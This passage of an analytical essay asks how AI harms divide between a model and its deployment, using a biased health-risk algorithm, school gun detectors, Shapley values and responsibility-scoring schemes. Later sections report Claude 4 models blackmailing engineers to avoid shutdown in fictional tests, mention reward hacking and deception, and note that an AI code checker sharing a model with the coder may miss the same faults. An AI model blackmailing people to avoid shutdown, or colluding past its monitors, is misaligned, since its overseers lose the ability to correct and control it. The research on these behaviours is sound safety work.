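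Changing the label did not reduce the $1,801 gap or address its causes. It didn't add places to the program, which enrolled only 1.3 percent of the sample, so a better score helps one patient partly by moving another down the list. The new label may also have a milder form of the old problem. Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024), in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, point out that a model trained on whether a doctor has ever diagnosed someone with diabetes could underestimate the risk in groups with less access to care. A count of chronic conditions has the same weakness if it relies on diagnoses, so the remaining bias may have been larger than 7,758 conditions.

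### What has changed since 2019

These figures describe one hospital's use of the product more than a decade ago, and the 84 percent reduction comes from an experiment with scores, not from patients' care. Obermeyer and colleagues said they hoped to put the improvements into a later version. New York's financial services and health departments wrote to UnitedHealth Group, Optum's parent company, according to press coverage in the AI Incident Database.

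Later research has made the problem easier to find and given developers more ways to reduce it. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* introduced AEquity, a method that could identify the less biased label from a sample of 1,024 patients, about 3 percent of the available data. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) studied what developers can do when cost is their only label. Using a synthetic version of the hospital's data, they trained one model on everything available and another on current health alone, without past costs or demographics. The second model found more high-need patients and enrolled more Black patients at every program size. Past spending helps predict future spending partly because it reflects access to care, so leaving it out can make a cost model better at finding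 sick people. Coots and colleagues conclude that this kind of bias can be fixed and prevented in at least some circumstances.

A 2024 federal regulation requires health providers to make reasonable efforts to identify their uses of decision-support tools, with a compliance date of May 1, 2025. But the American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* says the government's plans for enforcing it are unclear. A court has since struck down parts of the regulation, but LeadingAge's *HHS No Longer Enforcing Prohibition Against Gender Identity Discrimination* says those parts concern the definition of sex discrimination.

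### Changing what comes before or after the score

A *structural intervention* changes the conditions that feed into an algorithm's decision, or the consequences that follow, without changing the algorithm itself. The term comes from Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government. For example, if judges use a risk score to decide whom to detain, a government could shorten detention and fund social services so that a high score does less damage.

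Zhang and Hosoi (2024), in *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality*, built a mathematical model of this idea for mortgages. Each applicant has some probability π of paying on time, and the lender approves everyone above a threshold. Paying on time raises a borrower's π by an amount k, because it builds credit and wealth. Paying late lowers it by c × k, where c is the severity of the penalty. The expected change for an approved borrower is

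k × [π − c(1 − π)],

which is positive only if π is greater than c/(1 + c).

Suppose k is 0.02 and c is 3. Borrowers then need a π above 0.75 to gain on average. Someone at 0.9 gains 0.012 on average, someone at 0.8 gains 0.004, and someone at 0.7 loses 0.004. The people who start ahead gain the most, so if one group has higher probabilities throughout, lending widens the gap between the groups. Raising the threshold above 0.75 only excludes more people from the gains. Lowering it below 0.75 may narrow the gap, but only by approving people who will lose on average. Any threshold that narrows the gap leaves the better-off group worse off than it could have been, without benefiting the other group.

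If c falls to 1, the borrower at 0.9 can expect to gain 0.016, the one at 0.8 gains 0.012, and even the one at 0.7 gains 0.008. Everybody does better, and the difference between the first two borrowers' gains is half what it was. Zhang and Hosoi suggest lowering c by reducing the damage that one late payment does to a credit score, or by letting more borrowers pause their payments in a crisis.

The data support this point less clearly than the formula does. In a simulation with Massachusetts mortgage data, the best policy depended on how much penalties could fall and how much the policymaker valued equality over average outcomes, and sometimes changing only the threshold was best. Zhang and Hosoi note that mortgage penalties for one late payment are already fairly lenient, and that their model may suit renters better because a single missed rent payment is more likely to lead to an eviction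 filing.

In the health case, an intervention before the score might provide transport to clinics, and one after it might pay for more places in the program. A hospital could also change how it uses the scores. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated enrolling the same number of patients at each score level but choosing those predicted to have the most chronic conditions. Black patients made up 26.9 percent of those enrolled, compared with 29.2 percent if the hospital ignored cost and selected on predicted health alone. So a hospital could have got most of the benefit without changing Optum's model, although it would have needed a second model to predict illness.

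### How far the analogy holds

The most obvious difference between a model and a worker is that the model has no preferences. Ross's explanation of how Jason lost his job relies on Jason's wish to work. The cost label helped determine what kind of model the health algorithm became, rather than stopping it from acting on a preference.

This removes the part of Haslanger's account that concerns reasonable choices and complaints about unfair options, since an algorithm has no such complaints, although the patients it scores may. The causal part still applies, because something can be constrained without making choices. Ross gives as examples a mouse in a maze and a ball in a pinball machine, and in *Causal Constraints in the Life and Social Sciences* (2023) she also finds causal constraints in neuroscience and physiology. AI agents, which select actions in pursuit of a goal, are more like Jason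 in one respect. An agent without permission to make payments can't make them, whatever goal its user has given it.

Some of Ross's four features of a causal constraint apply to models better than others. A constraint limits the possible outcomes, and training a model to predict cost does this by ruling out most of the ways it could have ranked patients. A constraint is also external to what it limits, as a bus timetable is to Jason, but this holds for a model only during training, when unequal spending is a fact about the world outside it. Afterwards the pattern is also in the model's parameters, and it would stay there until somebody retrained the model, even if the inequality ended.

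In Jason's case, the structure is the fixed factor, but with an AI model, the fixed factor may be the model itself. Many institutions may use the same model, and each can choose its own thresholds and procedures. A hospital that has bought a risk score can change how it uses the score but not the model that produces it. The same was true of the two Maryland school districts that installed Omnilert's detector and sent its alerts to different people. For the manufacturer, the deployment is the fixed factor, because it can retrain the model but cannot run its customers' institutions. Someone who assumes that the deployment is always fixed and the model always varies will misidentify the constraint in many cases.

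The last feature, guiding an outcome instead of triggering it, depends on whose behavior we are explaining. A patient's score passing the 97th percentile triggers a place on the program's list, while the choice of label helps determine which patients score that high. For the doctors, however, the score works like a structure. The program asked them to consider only patients above the 55th percentile, so they might never consider a sick patient with a low score. The score came from outside the clinic, an individual doctor couldn't change it, and it shaped the doctors' decisions without fully determining them. It therefore has all four features of a constraint on the doctors, even though it is the output of a model.

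Haslanger's point about stability, that someone else in Lisa's position might well choose as she did, also carries over. Obermeyer and colleagues trained their own cost model on the hospital's data, and it put few Black patients in the highest-risk group, as Optum's did. Any accurate predictor of cost would have a similar bias if a hospital used it to measure need while spending remained unequal. The structural explanation therefore explains more than a description of one model's parameters, because it also applies to another cost model that a hospital might buy as a replacement.

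A structural explanation of a model's output can be about the conditions under which the developer built the model rather than its deployment. Optum's choice of label, for example, followed industry practice. Care management programs aim partly to save money, and the Society of Actuaries judged the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost.

Similar pressures may shape the behavior of chatbots. In *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics*, Sarkar and Faik (2026) list decisions that companies make when they train generative models to follow instructions and values, including who rates the answers, how much to pay them, what to do when raters disagree, and whether to use another AI system instead of people. They propose examining whether the reasoning behind these decisions comes from the market, a profession, the state or some other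 institution. The paper offers a method of analysis and doesn't measure how much such pressures change a model's behavior. But if commercial pressure led a company to reward flattering answers, the resulting tendency to flatter would be a model property with a structural cause, and it would be present in every product that used the model.

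## Can a harm be divided into a model's share and a deployment's share?

A model and its deployment are interacting causes of a harm when the effect of each depends on the other. In that case, there may be no single correct way to divide the harm between them, even for someone who knew every relevant number. A hypothetical school alarm, much simpler than the one at Kenwood, shows why.

### Two detectors and two procedures

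Suppose a school screens students 100,000 times in a period when nobody brings a gun, so every alarm is false. Detector A raises a false alarm in 1 percent of screenings and detector B in 0.1 percent. Under procedure X, the school calls the police at every alarm. Under procedure Y, a person checks each alarm first and stops 95 percent of the false ones. The table gives the number of wrongful police responses for each combination.

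| | Procedure X (no check) | Procedure Y (a person checks) |
|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 1,000 | 50 |
| Detector B | 100 | 5 |

If the school starts with A and X and ends with B and Y, wrongful responses fall by 995. If it replaces the detector first, responses fall from 1,000 to 100 and then to 5, so the detector gets credit for 900 and the procedure for 95. If it changes the procedure first, responses fall from 1,000 to 50 and then to 5, so the procedure gets credit for 950 and the detector for 45.

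The order matters because, on average, either change alone would have prevented the same 855 of the 1,000 wrongful responses, and whichever change comes first gets the credit for them. Only the better detector would have prevented another 45, only the check would have prevented another 95, and 5 would have happened anyway.

This means one critic can truthfully say that a better detector would have prevented 90 percent of the wrongful responses, and another that a human check would have prevented 95 percent. The figures add up to 185 percent because either measure alone would have prevented most of the incidents, so neither figure is a share of the harm.

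### Averaging over the orders

Game theorists have a standard method for this, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing what a group achieves together. Each member's share is the average of what it adds on joining, taken over every order in which the members could join. The detector adds 900 in one order and 45 in the other, so its *Shapley value* is 472.5. The procedure adds 95 in the first order and 950 in the second, so its value is 522.5, and the two values sum to 995.

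With n contributors, the share of contributor i is

Σ [ |J|! × (n − |J| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(J and i) − v(J) ],

where the sum covers every group J that leaves out i, |J| is the size of the group, and v is the total effect a group produces. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of J come before i. With two contributors it is always one half.

The rule is attractive partly because the shares add up to the total, contributors who make the same difference get the same share, and a contributor who never makes a difference gets nothing. Mu and Najib (2026) prove these properties for their version of the rule in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*.

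In the school example, the rule splits the 855 cases equally. Each case needed both a false alarm and the lack of a check, so the equal split doesn't describe what happened, though it may be a fair way for two parties to share a bill.

The result also depends on the alternatives. Suppose the only realistic alternative to procedure X is a hurried reviewer who stops half the false alarms. Wrongful responses would then be 500 with detector A and 50 with detector B. The detector's share would rise from 47 percent to 71 percent (675 out of 950), even though the detectors are the same as before.

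### Counting responses or comparing ratios

So far the example has measured effects by subtraction. If we measure them by division, the detector and the procedure don't interact. Detector B cuts wrongful responses to a tenth under either procedure, and the check cuts them to a twentieth with either detector. Together they cut wrongful responses by a factor of 200, from 1,000 to 5, and each has the same effect whichever is introduced first. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplying becomes adding, the detector accounts for log 10 / log 200, or about 43 percent, of the reduction, and the procedure accounts for the other 57 percent.

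The right scale depends on the purpose. Another school that wants to predict detector B's effect needs the factor of ten, because its starting number will be different. Somebody deciding where to spend money will usually care about the number of students spared, which can be 900 or 45 for the same tenfold reduction.

The neat ratios also depend on the reviewer being equally good at stopping both detectors' mistakes, which may well not be the case. A better detector probably makes fewer easy mistakes, and the ones that remain may fool people too, as the picture from Kenwood fooled Omnilert's staff. Suppose the reviewer can stop only half of detector B's 100 false alarms. Then B with a check leads to 50 wrongful responses, the same as A with a check, so the better detector makes no difference once somebody is checking, and the effects interact on both scales.

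### Lewontin's argument about variance

The geneticist Richard Lewontin made a more general version of this argument in 1974, in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (reprinted 2006). If two men lay bricks to build a wall, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each man laid. But if one of them makes all the mortar and his partner does all the laying, comparing the amounts of mortar and brick would be an absurd way to decide how much of the wall each man built. Lewontin thought it equally absurd to say how many inches of a man's height come from his genes and how many from his environment.

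Researchers often ask instead how much of the *variation* between people goes with differences in their genes and how much with differences in their environments. The usual method, analysis of variance, splits each person's difference from the population average into parts for genotype, environment and their interaction, plus a remainder. Lewontin objected that the answer depends on which genotypes and environments are common, so it describes one population at one time and not how the causes work.

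The school example shows this. Suppose that in one district half the schools have detector A and nine in ten use procedure X, with the detectors spread evenly across the procedures. The detector accounts for about 80 percent of the variance in wrongful responses between schools, and the procedure for 12 percent. In another district, nine in ten schools have detector A and half use each procedure. There the detector accounts for 9 percent and the procedure for 84 percent. The same table of four numbers describes the schools in both districts, and only the mix of detectors and procedures differs. If every school in a district had detector A, the detector would account for none of the variance, however many false alarms it raised.

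Lewontin also showed that removing a source of variation can increase the total variation. Suppose half the schools have each detector and half use each procedure, again evenly mixed. The standard deviation between schools is about 412 wrongful responses. If all the schools adopt procedure X, the standard deviation rises to 450, because the difference between the detectors has a larger effect without a check.

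He worried that people would read a high heritability as evidence that changing the environment would do little. He pointed out that some inherited metabolic disorders are treatable. People could make the same mistake about AI. If many hospitals use the same model, most of the variation in harm between them will come from how they use it, but this wouldn't show that improving the model would do little.

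Some later writers have refined the argument. *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance* (Northcott, 2006) separates two questions: how much each factor contributed in a single case, which most people agree makes no sense to ask, and which factor is responsible for more variation in a population, which may have an answer. But Northcott considers analysis of variance a poor tool even for the population question. *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited* (Taylor, 2006) objects that Lewontin's examples conflate observed effects with the measurable factors behind them. Likewise, we can learn that schools with detector B have fewer wrongful responses without learning whether the training data or the alarm threshold made the difference.

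Lewontin wanted researchers to study the *norm of reaction*, a table of the outcome for each combination of genotype and environment. The two-by-two table above is a small example, which shows what each change available to the school would do but doesn't divide the harm into shares. Lewontin thought such tables were impossible to obtain for complex human traits, because nobody can put the same genotype through many environments. AI models are easier to study this way, because a developer can run exact copies of one model under several procedures.

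He allowed one exception, for effects that simply add up. If police also wrongly stopped 20 students for reasons unrelated to the detector, we could count those stops separately, like the bricks.

### Why people still name one cause

People's judgments about what caused an accident don't behave like shares of a fixed total. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked 50 people about a user who tells an AI system to make money, which it does by hacking bank accounts. On separate scales from 0 to 100, they rated the AI's causal role at 80 on average and the user's at 42. In a later experiment where the user ordered the hacking, the user was rated 82 and the AI 62. When the story also mentioned the developer, the user's rating fell but the AI's did not.

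People often pick whatever is abnormal or breaks a rule as the cause. *Cause and Norm* (Hitchcock and Knobe, 2009) describes an experiment in which an administrative assistant and a professor each take a pen from a receptionist's desk, leaving the receptionist none to write down an important message. Only the assistant was allowed to take one. On a scale from 1 to 7, people's agreement that the professor caused the problem averaged 5.2, compared with 2.8 for the assistant, although the problem wouldn't have happened unless both had taken pens. People do the same when blame doesn't apply. In another case, a machine short-circuits because two wires touch the battery when only one is supposed to, and people picked the misplaced wire as the cause.

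Hitchcock and Knobe think this habit is useful because it usually directs attention to a good place to intervene. Making the professor follow the rule is better than depriving the assistant of a pen, and putting the wire back where the designers wanted it is less likely to cause new trouble. In the school example, their account would favour the detector as the cause if most schools had detector B, and the procedure if the school skipped a check that its own rules required. It gives no clear answer if the school broke its rules and also had an unusually bad detector. If every company sold detectors as bad as A, their errors would start to seem normal, and the same harm would seem more attributable to the schools.

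The habit also works against structural explanations. In *What Explains Causal Selection?*, Woodward discusses a measure of causal strength by Icard, Kominsky and Knobe that fits many of the experiments. When an outcome needs both C and A, the strength of C is

1 − P(C) + P(A) × P(C),

where P is how often each occurs. With detector A and procedure X, a false alarm occurs in 1 percent of screenings and the lack of a check in all of them. The false alarm therefore has a strength of 1 and the missing check a strength of only 0.01, even though a check would have prevented 950 of the 1,000 wrongful responses. Arrangements that never vary hardly register as causes on this measure. Experiments by Cheng and Novick similarly found that people don't count a factor as a cause of an event if it is always present, as oxygen is when something catches fire.

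Another approach is to attribute the harm to whatever would be cheapest to change. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed that the cause of an accident be taken to be the party who could have avoided it at the lowest cost, so that this party has a reason to avoid the next one. Suppose detector B would cost the school $45,000 more and a reviewer would cost $95,000. Starting from A and X, switching to detector B would cost $50 per wrongful response prevented and adding the reviewer would cost $100, so the detector counts as the cause. But if the price of detector B tripled, the procedure would become the cause of incidents that had already happened. Cost is therefore more useful for choosing a remedy than for explaining the harm. Even when choosing a remedy, the school has to account for the interaction, because once it has detector B, the reviewer prevents only 95 more wrongful responses,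 at $1,000 each.

Another option is to pick the most stable cause. Woodward (2009), in *Causation in Biology*, calls a causal relationship stable if it still holds when background conditions change. His example in the paper on causal selection is a malnourished person who dies of an infection. Without that infection, another might have killed them, but a well-nourished person would probably have survived any of them. Doctors usually name the infection on death certificates, but public health researchers may prefer to name malnutrition, and Woodward thinks the researchers' choice has much merit.

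Procedure X is a stable cause, as malnutrition is. It turns a false alarm into a police response whether the camera saw a snack bag or an umbrella, and it would do the same with another company's detector. But detector A is also stable, because its false alarms will send police after innocent students in every district that doesn't check them. So which cause is more stable depends on whether we compare different detectors in one school or different schools using the same detector.

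Woodward separates all of these criteria from the question of whether something is a cause at all, which he thinks has a yes or no answer. By that standard, the detector and the procedure are both causes of most of the wrongful responses.

### Scoring the parties in a deployment chain

Several researchers have nonetheless proposed formulas that give each party behind an AI system a responsibility score. In Mu and Najib's example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction and neither brakes. If they had tried to stop, one would have failed with probability 0.2 and the other with probability 0.6. A crash was certain with neither braking, and would have had a probability of 0.12 if both had braked. Shapley's rule divides the difference of 0.88 between the cars, giving 0.64 to the one more likely to stop and 0.24 to the other. In the school example, with B and Y as the alternatives, the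 method assigns 472.5 to the developer and 522.5 to the school, and nobody is responsible for the 5 that would have happened anyway.

To get these scores, the method assumes that everyone outside the group under consideration does whatever makes the harm least likely. Taken literally, that includes the developer refusing to sell the detector and the school switching it off. Either would have prevented all 1,000 wrongful responses, so the developer and the school get 500 each, whatever the detector's error rate. If the police dispatcher could also have refused to send anyone, each party gets a third, and the deployment's share rises from a half to two-thirds only because it contains two parties instead of one. But a detector that is switched off misses every gun, so somebody has to weigh false alarms against missed guns when deciding which alternatives it was reasonable to expect of each party.

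Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, propose a more elaborate scheme for AI agents. A party's causal contribution is the probability of the harm minus what that probability would have been without the party's relevant decisions. Its responsibility is proportional to this contribution if the party should reasonably have foreseen the harm, and zero otherwise. Institutions such as regulators and standards bodies bear the rest, so that the scores add up to 1. In the school example, the contributions of the developer and the school would be in the ratio 900 to 950. But if the developer could not have foreseen that a school would call the police without checking, its score would drop to zero. The formula also leaves the institutions' share undetermined, because it sets only the ratio between the parties' scores.

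The formula of Hu and colleagues has trouble with harms that have more than one sufficient cause. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers, 2023) discusses two snipers who shoot a victim through the heart at the same moment. Neither could have saved the victim by holding fire, yet both are clearly responsible. The formula puts each sniper's contribution at zero. The same would happen if a school ran two detectors from different companies and both mistook the same umbrella for a gun. Shapley's rule does better because it gives each cause a half share.

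Value judgments are most explicit in the choice of weights. Hu and colleagues score each party separately on dimensions such as standards, regulation and professional practice, and take a weighted average. Suppose the developer scores 0.8 on standards and 0.2 on practice, and the school scores the reverse. With equal weights, they are equally responsible. If standards count three times as much as practice, the developer gets 0.65 and the school 0.35. If practice counts three times as much, these results are reversed. Hu and colleagues acknowledge the concern that no set of weights is legitimate for everyone, but argue that it is better to have these disagreements in the open. That is a good reason to write the weights down, but people who disagree about who is responsible can still disagree about which weights to use.

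The experiments in the paper don't settle such disagreements either. They show that software can often predict from an agent's early steps that a task will fail, which may be useful for stopping the agent in time. But a step that predicts failure doesn't necessarily cause it, and a person still has to decide which party is responsible for the step.

Other schemes build in different values. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, measure blame by how much an action raised the risk compared with a chosen alternative, then reduce it if the action saved money. A school that saved a lot by not hiring a reviewer would therefore be less to blame than one that saved little. They also hold an AI system partly responsible for not asking for human help even when the human would have made the same mistake, because they think a responsible system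 should ask. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, compared several rules and found that Shapley's rule can fail to give agents an incentive to perform better, and that the Banzhaf index, another well-known rule, can assign them too much blame.

The scores could instead be used only to rank causes. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) suggests that they may have no meaning beyond this ranking. But even the ranking can depend on the alternatives, since the detector ranked second when the reviewer was good and first when the reviewer was hurried.

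*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) recommends allocating responsibility by each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm, without combining these factors into one number. The factors can support different allocations. For example, the developer probably knows the detector's error rate best, while the school controls who calls the police.

Victims can receive compensation before anyone divides the harm between model and deployment. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) notes how hard it is to prove each company's proportional contribution when one supplies the data, another trains the model, a third adapts it and a fourth deploys it. It points to the vaccine injury fund, where about 60 percent of awards come from settlements that leave open whether a vaccine caused the injury. A similar fund for AI could pay a wrongly handcuffed student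 before anyone agreed on the detector's share of the harm.

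## Which harms can be located in the model itself?

Even when there is no correct way to divide a harm between model and deployment, harms differ in how much they depend on deployment. Some outputs do damage no matter who receives them, while others are harmless unless someone misuses them. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that the second kind is the norm, and that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it.

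### An email that could be marketing or phishing

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, in which an attacker sends emails that trick people into opening a harmful link or attachment. In small tests, they found that language models could write persuasive phishing emails tailored to a particular person. But such an email might only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click a link. The harmful part is the page behind the link, which the model has no access to, and a marketing department could ask for almost the same text.

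If phishers and marketers send word-for-word identical requests, a model that receives only the text has to treat them alike. If it refuses 30 percent of the phishers, it will refuse 30 percent of the marketers too. Its AUC for telling the two groups apart is 0.5, no better than chance. The developer can change how often the model refuses, but this only trades missed misuse against false refusals. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) adds that safety systems that consider context usually infer it from the request itself, so an attacker can make that context up.

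Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that someone trying to make a biological weapon would mostly ask ordinary questions about biology, so the only way to ensure that a model didn't help would be to have it refuse all bioengineering requests. Someone spreading disinformation could ask for accurate summaries of real news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. They cite research finding that true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones did. They therefore want most defenses against misuse to be outside the model, such as email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses.

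### The exceptions, and the cost of refusing

The argument is mainly about misuse, but Narayanan and Kapoor think it also applies, less strongly, to many other failures, including bias, accidents and reward hacking (when a model finds a way to score well without doing what the task was for). They exclude overreliance on flawed legal or medical advice, where they agree that studying the model makes sense. They also exclude content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children, and say developers should train models to refuse requests for it.

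Narayanan and Kapoor originally included sexual images of non-consenting adults in their list of exceptions. A reader pointed out that these images are more like phishing emails, since a model cannot detect whether the person pictured consented. Narayanan and Kapoor corrected the essay, but noted that many developers refuse to generate any nudes, which limits users much less than refusing to write any emails would.

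A simple formula makes the comparison clearer. Suppose a share p of some type of request is harmful, refusing a harmful request prevents harm H, and refusing a legitimate one loses a benefit B. Refusing all of them is worthwhile if

p × H > (1 − p) × B.

Suppose answering a legitimate request does 1 unit of good (B) and answering a harmful one does 100 units of harm (H). If one in 1,000 requests for a persuasive email comes from a phisher, refusing them all prevents 0.1 units of harm per request and loses about 1 unit of benefit. If one in 20 requests for a nude is for a picture of someone who hasn't consented, refusing them all prevents 5 units of harm per request and loses 0.95 units of benefit. The model has no more information about consent than about phishing, but a blanket refusal makes sense in the second case. H is smaller if people can easily get the same thing elsewhere. This is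 one reason Narayanan and Kapoor want evaluators to measure *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds to what people could already do.

So the best remedy can be a change to the model even when the difference between a harmful use and a harmless one lies outside it. The legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe made a similar point in May 2024 in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. He agreed with parts of the essay but argued that some safety measures work best on the model and others on the system or its deployment, and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful. His claim is about where to intervene, while the essay's title sounds like a claim about what safety is. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that red teaming and alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend) are not useless, so the two sides mainly disagree about how common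 the exceptions are.

O'Keefe does not seem to have changed his mind. A 2025 paper he wrote with three colleagues on "law-following AI" proposes designing AI agents to obey the law, which relies partly on how the agents behave. Narayanan and Kapoor have kept their conclusion but changed the emphasis of their argument. They have since credited alignment with reducing harmful and biased outputs and slowing casual attackers. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they say their view of misuse depends on whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more. In 2024 they had said open models that find software vulnerabilities posed little marginal risk. They now accept that AI could upset the balance between attackers and defenders, at least for a time, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk. But because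 openly available models are only months behind the best closed ones, they think that restrictions on a model gain little time and that governments should invest in defenses.

This newer argument doesn't depend on models lacking context. Even if a model could recognize every phisher, an attacker could switch to one that doesn't refuse.

### Safety as a property of whole systems

Engineers who study accidents reach a similar conclusion for other reasons. Nancy Leveson, a system safety theorist, treats safety as an *emergent property* of a whole system, because it depends on how the parts interact. Kroll and colleagues adopt this view and stress that accidents can happen even when every part meets its specification.

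Suppose a medical chatbot correctly gives a dose as 15 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. Another program copies the number 15 into a pharmacy form, as its designers intended, and the form correctly treats it as the total dose. A child weighing 20 kilograms then gets 15 milligrams instead of 300. No benchmark for the chatbot would reveal a problem, because its answer was right.

A part's good record in one setting can also be misleading in another. According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem's success on a military tanker was enough evidence for using it on the 737 MAX-8. The version on the new aircraft differed in important ways, pilots did not know about the differences, and a series of fatal accidents followed. A chatbot's high score on exam questions could likewise be poor evidence of how it will do with frightened patients who leave out some of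 their symptoms.

But another of their examples shows how much a single part can matter. The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 after a rubber seal failed in the cold. This weakness was a property of the seal, and it would have endangered any shuttle that used the same seal on a cold enough morning. NASA's organization explains why the launch went ahead even though some people there knew of the risk. If safety is emergent, testing the seal can show that the shuttle is dangerous but not that it is safe. Similarly, model-level evaluation can show that an AI system is dangerous.

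*The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) makes a related distinction between safety and security. Security enforces a boundary somebody has drawn, such as a rule against helping to make weapons, while safety concerns the risk from the whole system, including the people who use it. A model could stay within every boundary in its developer's policy and still harm people in ways the policy didn't cover. Boundaries can still contribute to safety, since keeping a model away from dangerous tools reduces risk.

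### Upstream and downstream safety

In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) call the traditional approach *downstream* safety because engineers assess a product where people will use it. A humanoid robot in a care home needs limits on how hard it can press against frail residents, while in a factory the most important protection may be a way for maintenance workers to switch off its autonomy before they come close. *Upstream* safety is the work developers of general-purpose models do on the model itself, independent of any particular application, such as testing whether it can help someone build a weapon.

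A car-industry standard lets developers analyze a part as a "safety element out of context", independently of any particular vehicle. McDermid and colleagues found this difficult even for an electric motor, because analyzing all the possible layouts was harder than analyzing one real design. A carmaker might put a motor at each wheel, combine one on the rear axle with one at each front wheel, or use motors for the rear wheels only. A general-purpose model has far more possible uses than a motor.

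The best argument for addressing harms in the model is that its capabilities and dispositions carry over into every product that uses it. If a thousand companies build on a model that gives dangerous advice about mixing two medicines, the developer can correct the advice once, whereas correcting it in the products would require each company to notice the problem. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* attributes a similar argument to supporters of model-centered regulation, who say that developers can deal with some harmful outputs most efficiently while building the model. But a correction doesn't reach copies that people have already downloaded, and anyone who downloads the corrected model may be able to train the correction out of it.

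Sharing a model also creates what safety engineers call a *common cause failure*, in which one fault makes several things fail together. Suppose a company has one AI agent write code and a second one check it. The first makes a dangerous mistake in one task out of 100, and the second misses one mistake in 100. If these failures are independent, one dangerous mistake gets through in every 10,000 tasks. If both agents run on the same model and share its blind spot, the rate could be as high as one in 100. Testing each agent alone would not reveal this. The higher rate results from both the model's blind spot and the deployment choice to use the same model twice.

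McDermid and colleagues are more cautious about capabilities. A model that can acquire computing resources and run more copies of itself might use them to search for signs of cancer or to make pictures of cats. They suggest treating such a capability as a "particular risk", a term from aviation engineering. The standard example is an engine that bursts, throwing out debris that can cut power, hydraulic and fuel lines at once. Engineers prepare for this because the consequences are so widespread, even though the damage depends on what the debris hits. Similarly, a strong hacking ability belongs to the model, but the harm depends on who has access and what they can reach.

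### Is a disposition free of context?

A capability is what a model can do, and a disposition is what it tends to do. A disposition can be a property of the model even if it shows only in the right circumstances, just as a glass in a cupboard is fragile because it would break if dropped. For example, a model might be disposed to blackmail people but never do it because nobody has given it an email account and a secret to exploit.

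A model's tendency may be confined to narrow circumstances. If a model lies in only one kind of conversation, calling the model dishonest is too broad. To describe the tendency accurately, researchers would need a table of how the same model behaves in each setting, similar to Lewontin's norm of reaction.

*The Conscience Fallacy* argues that "rogueness" can't be a property of the model alone, because it measures how far the model's behavior is from a line that people drew. The label does depend on that line. Breaking into a computer is legitimate in an authorized security test and a crime without permission, even if every keystroke is the same. But a model may have a general tendency to check whether it has permission, or to carry on without checking, and that tendency is a property of the model wherever people draw the line.

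Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios in which the AI faced being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) traces this mainly to gaps in safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of ordinary chats, and the good behavior it taught did not fully extend to agents that use tools. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario was not called Claude. Companies often rename a model when they build products on it, so even this apparently trivial deployment choice may affect its disposition to misbehave.

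The researchers then tried several remedies on Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22 percent of test scenarios. They first trained it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI behaved well, but the rate fell only to 15 percent. Adding reasoning about ethics to the training examples reduced the rate to about 3 percent, and using a larger set of these examples reduced it to about 1 percent. But training directly on cases like the test did not improve results on separate audits, so the improvement was mostly limited to that kind of scenario.

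Training worked better with examples in which a user, rather than the AI, faced an ethical dilemma and asked for advice. It matched the best result with one twenty-eighth as much text and also improved behavior in a broader assessment. In another experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's written principles for Claude, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 percent. Kutasov and colleagues think it helps to teach a model why some actions are better than others, though they don't claim to fully understand why their methods work.

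OpenAI's results are also mixed. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes training one copy of a model on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well, and another copy on as many about AIs that behave badly, before further training in reasoning. The two copies differed in the expected direction on multiple-choice questions similar to the documents. In tests where they acted as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly from each other or from those of a model trained on neither set.

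By contrast, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, rewarded a model for traits such as honesty and openness to correction in realistic conversations. The trained model did better than a comparable model on 44 of 53 other evaluations, including tests of deception and reward hacking, and was harder to push into bad behavior with hostile instructions. When the researchers used only conversations about health, behavior improved in unrelated areas too. This is some of the best evidence that training can produce a disposition that carries over from one setting to another.

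It is still difficult to train dispositions into a model reliably. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Dispositions are therefore model properties to different degrees, and a developer has to show how widely a particular disposition holds across contexts.

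### When a model recognizes a test

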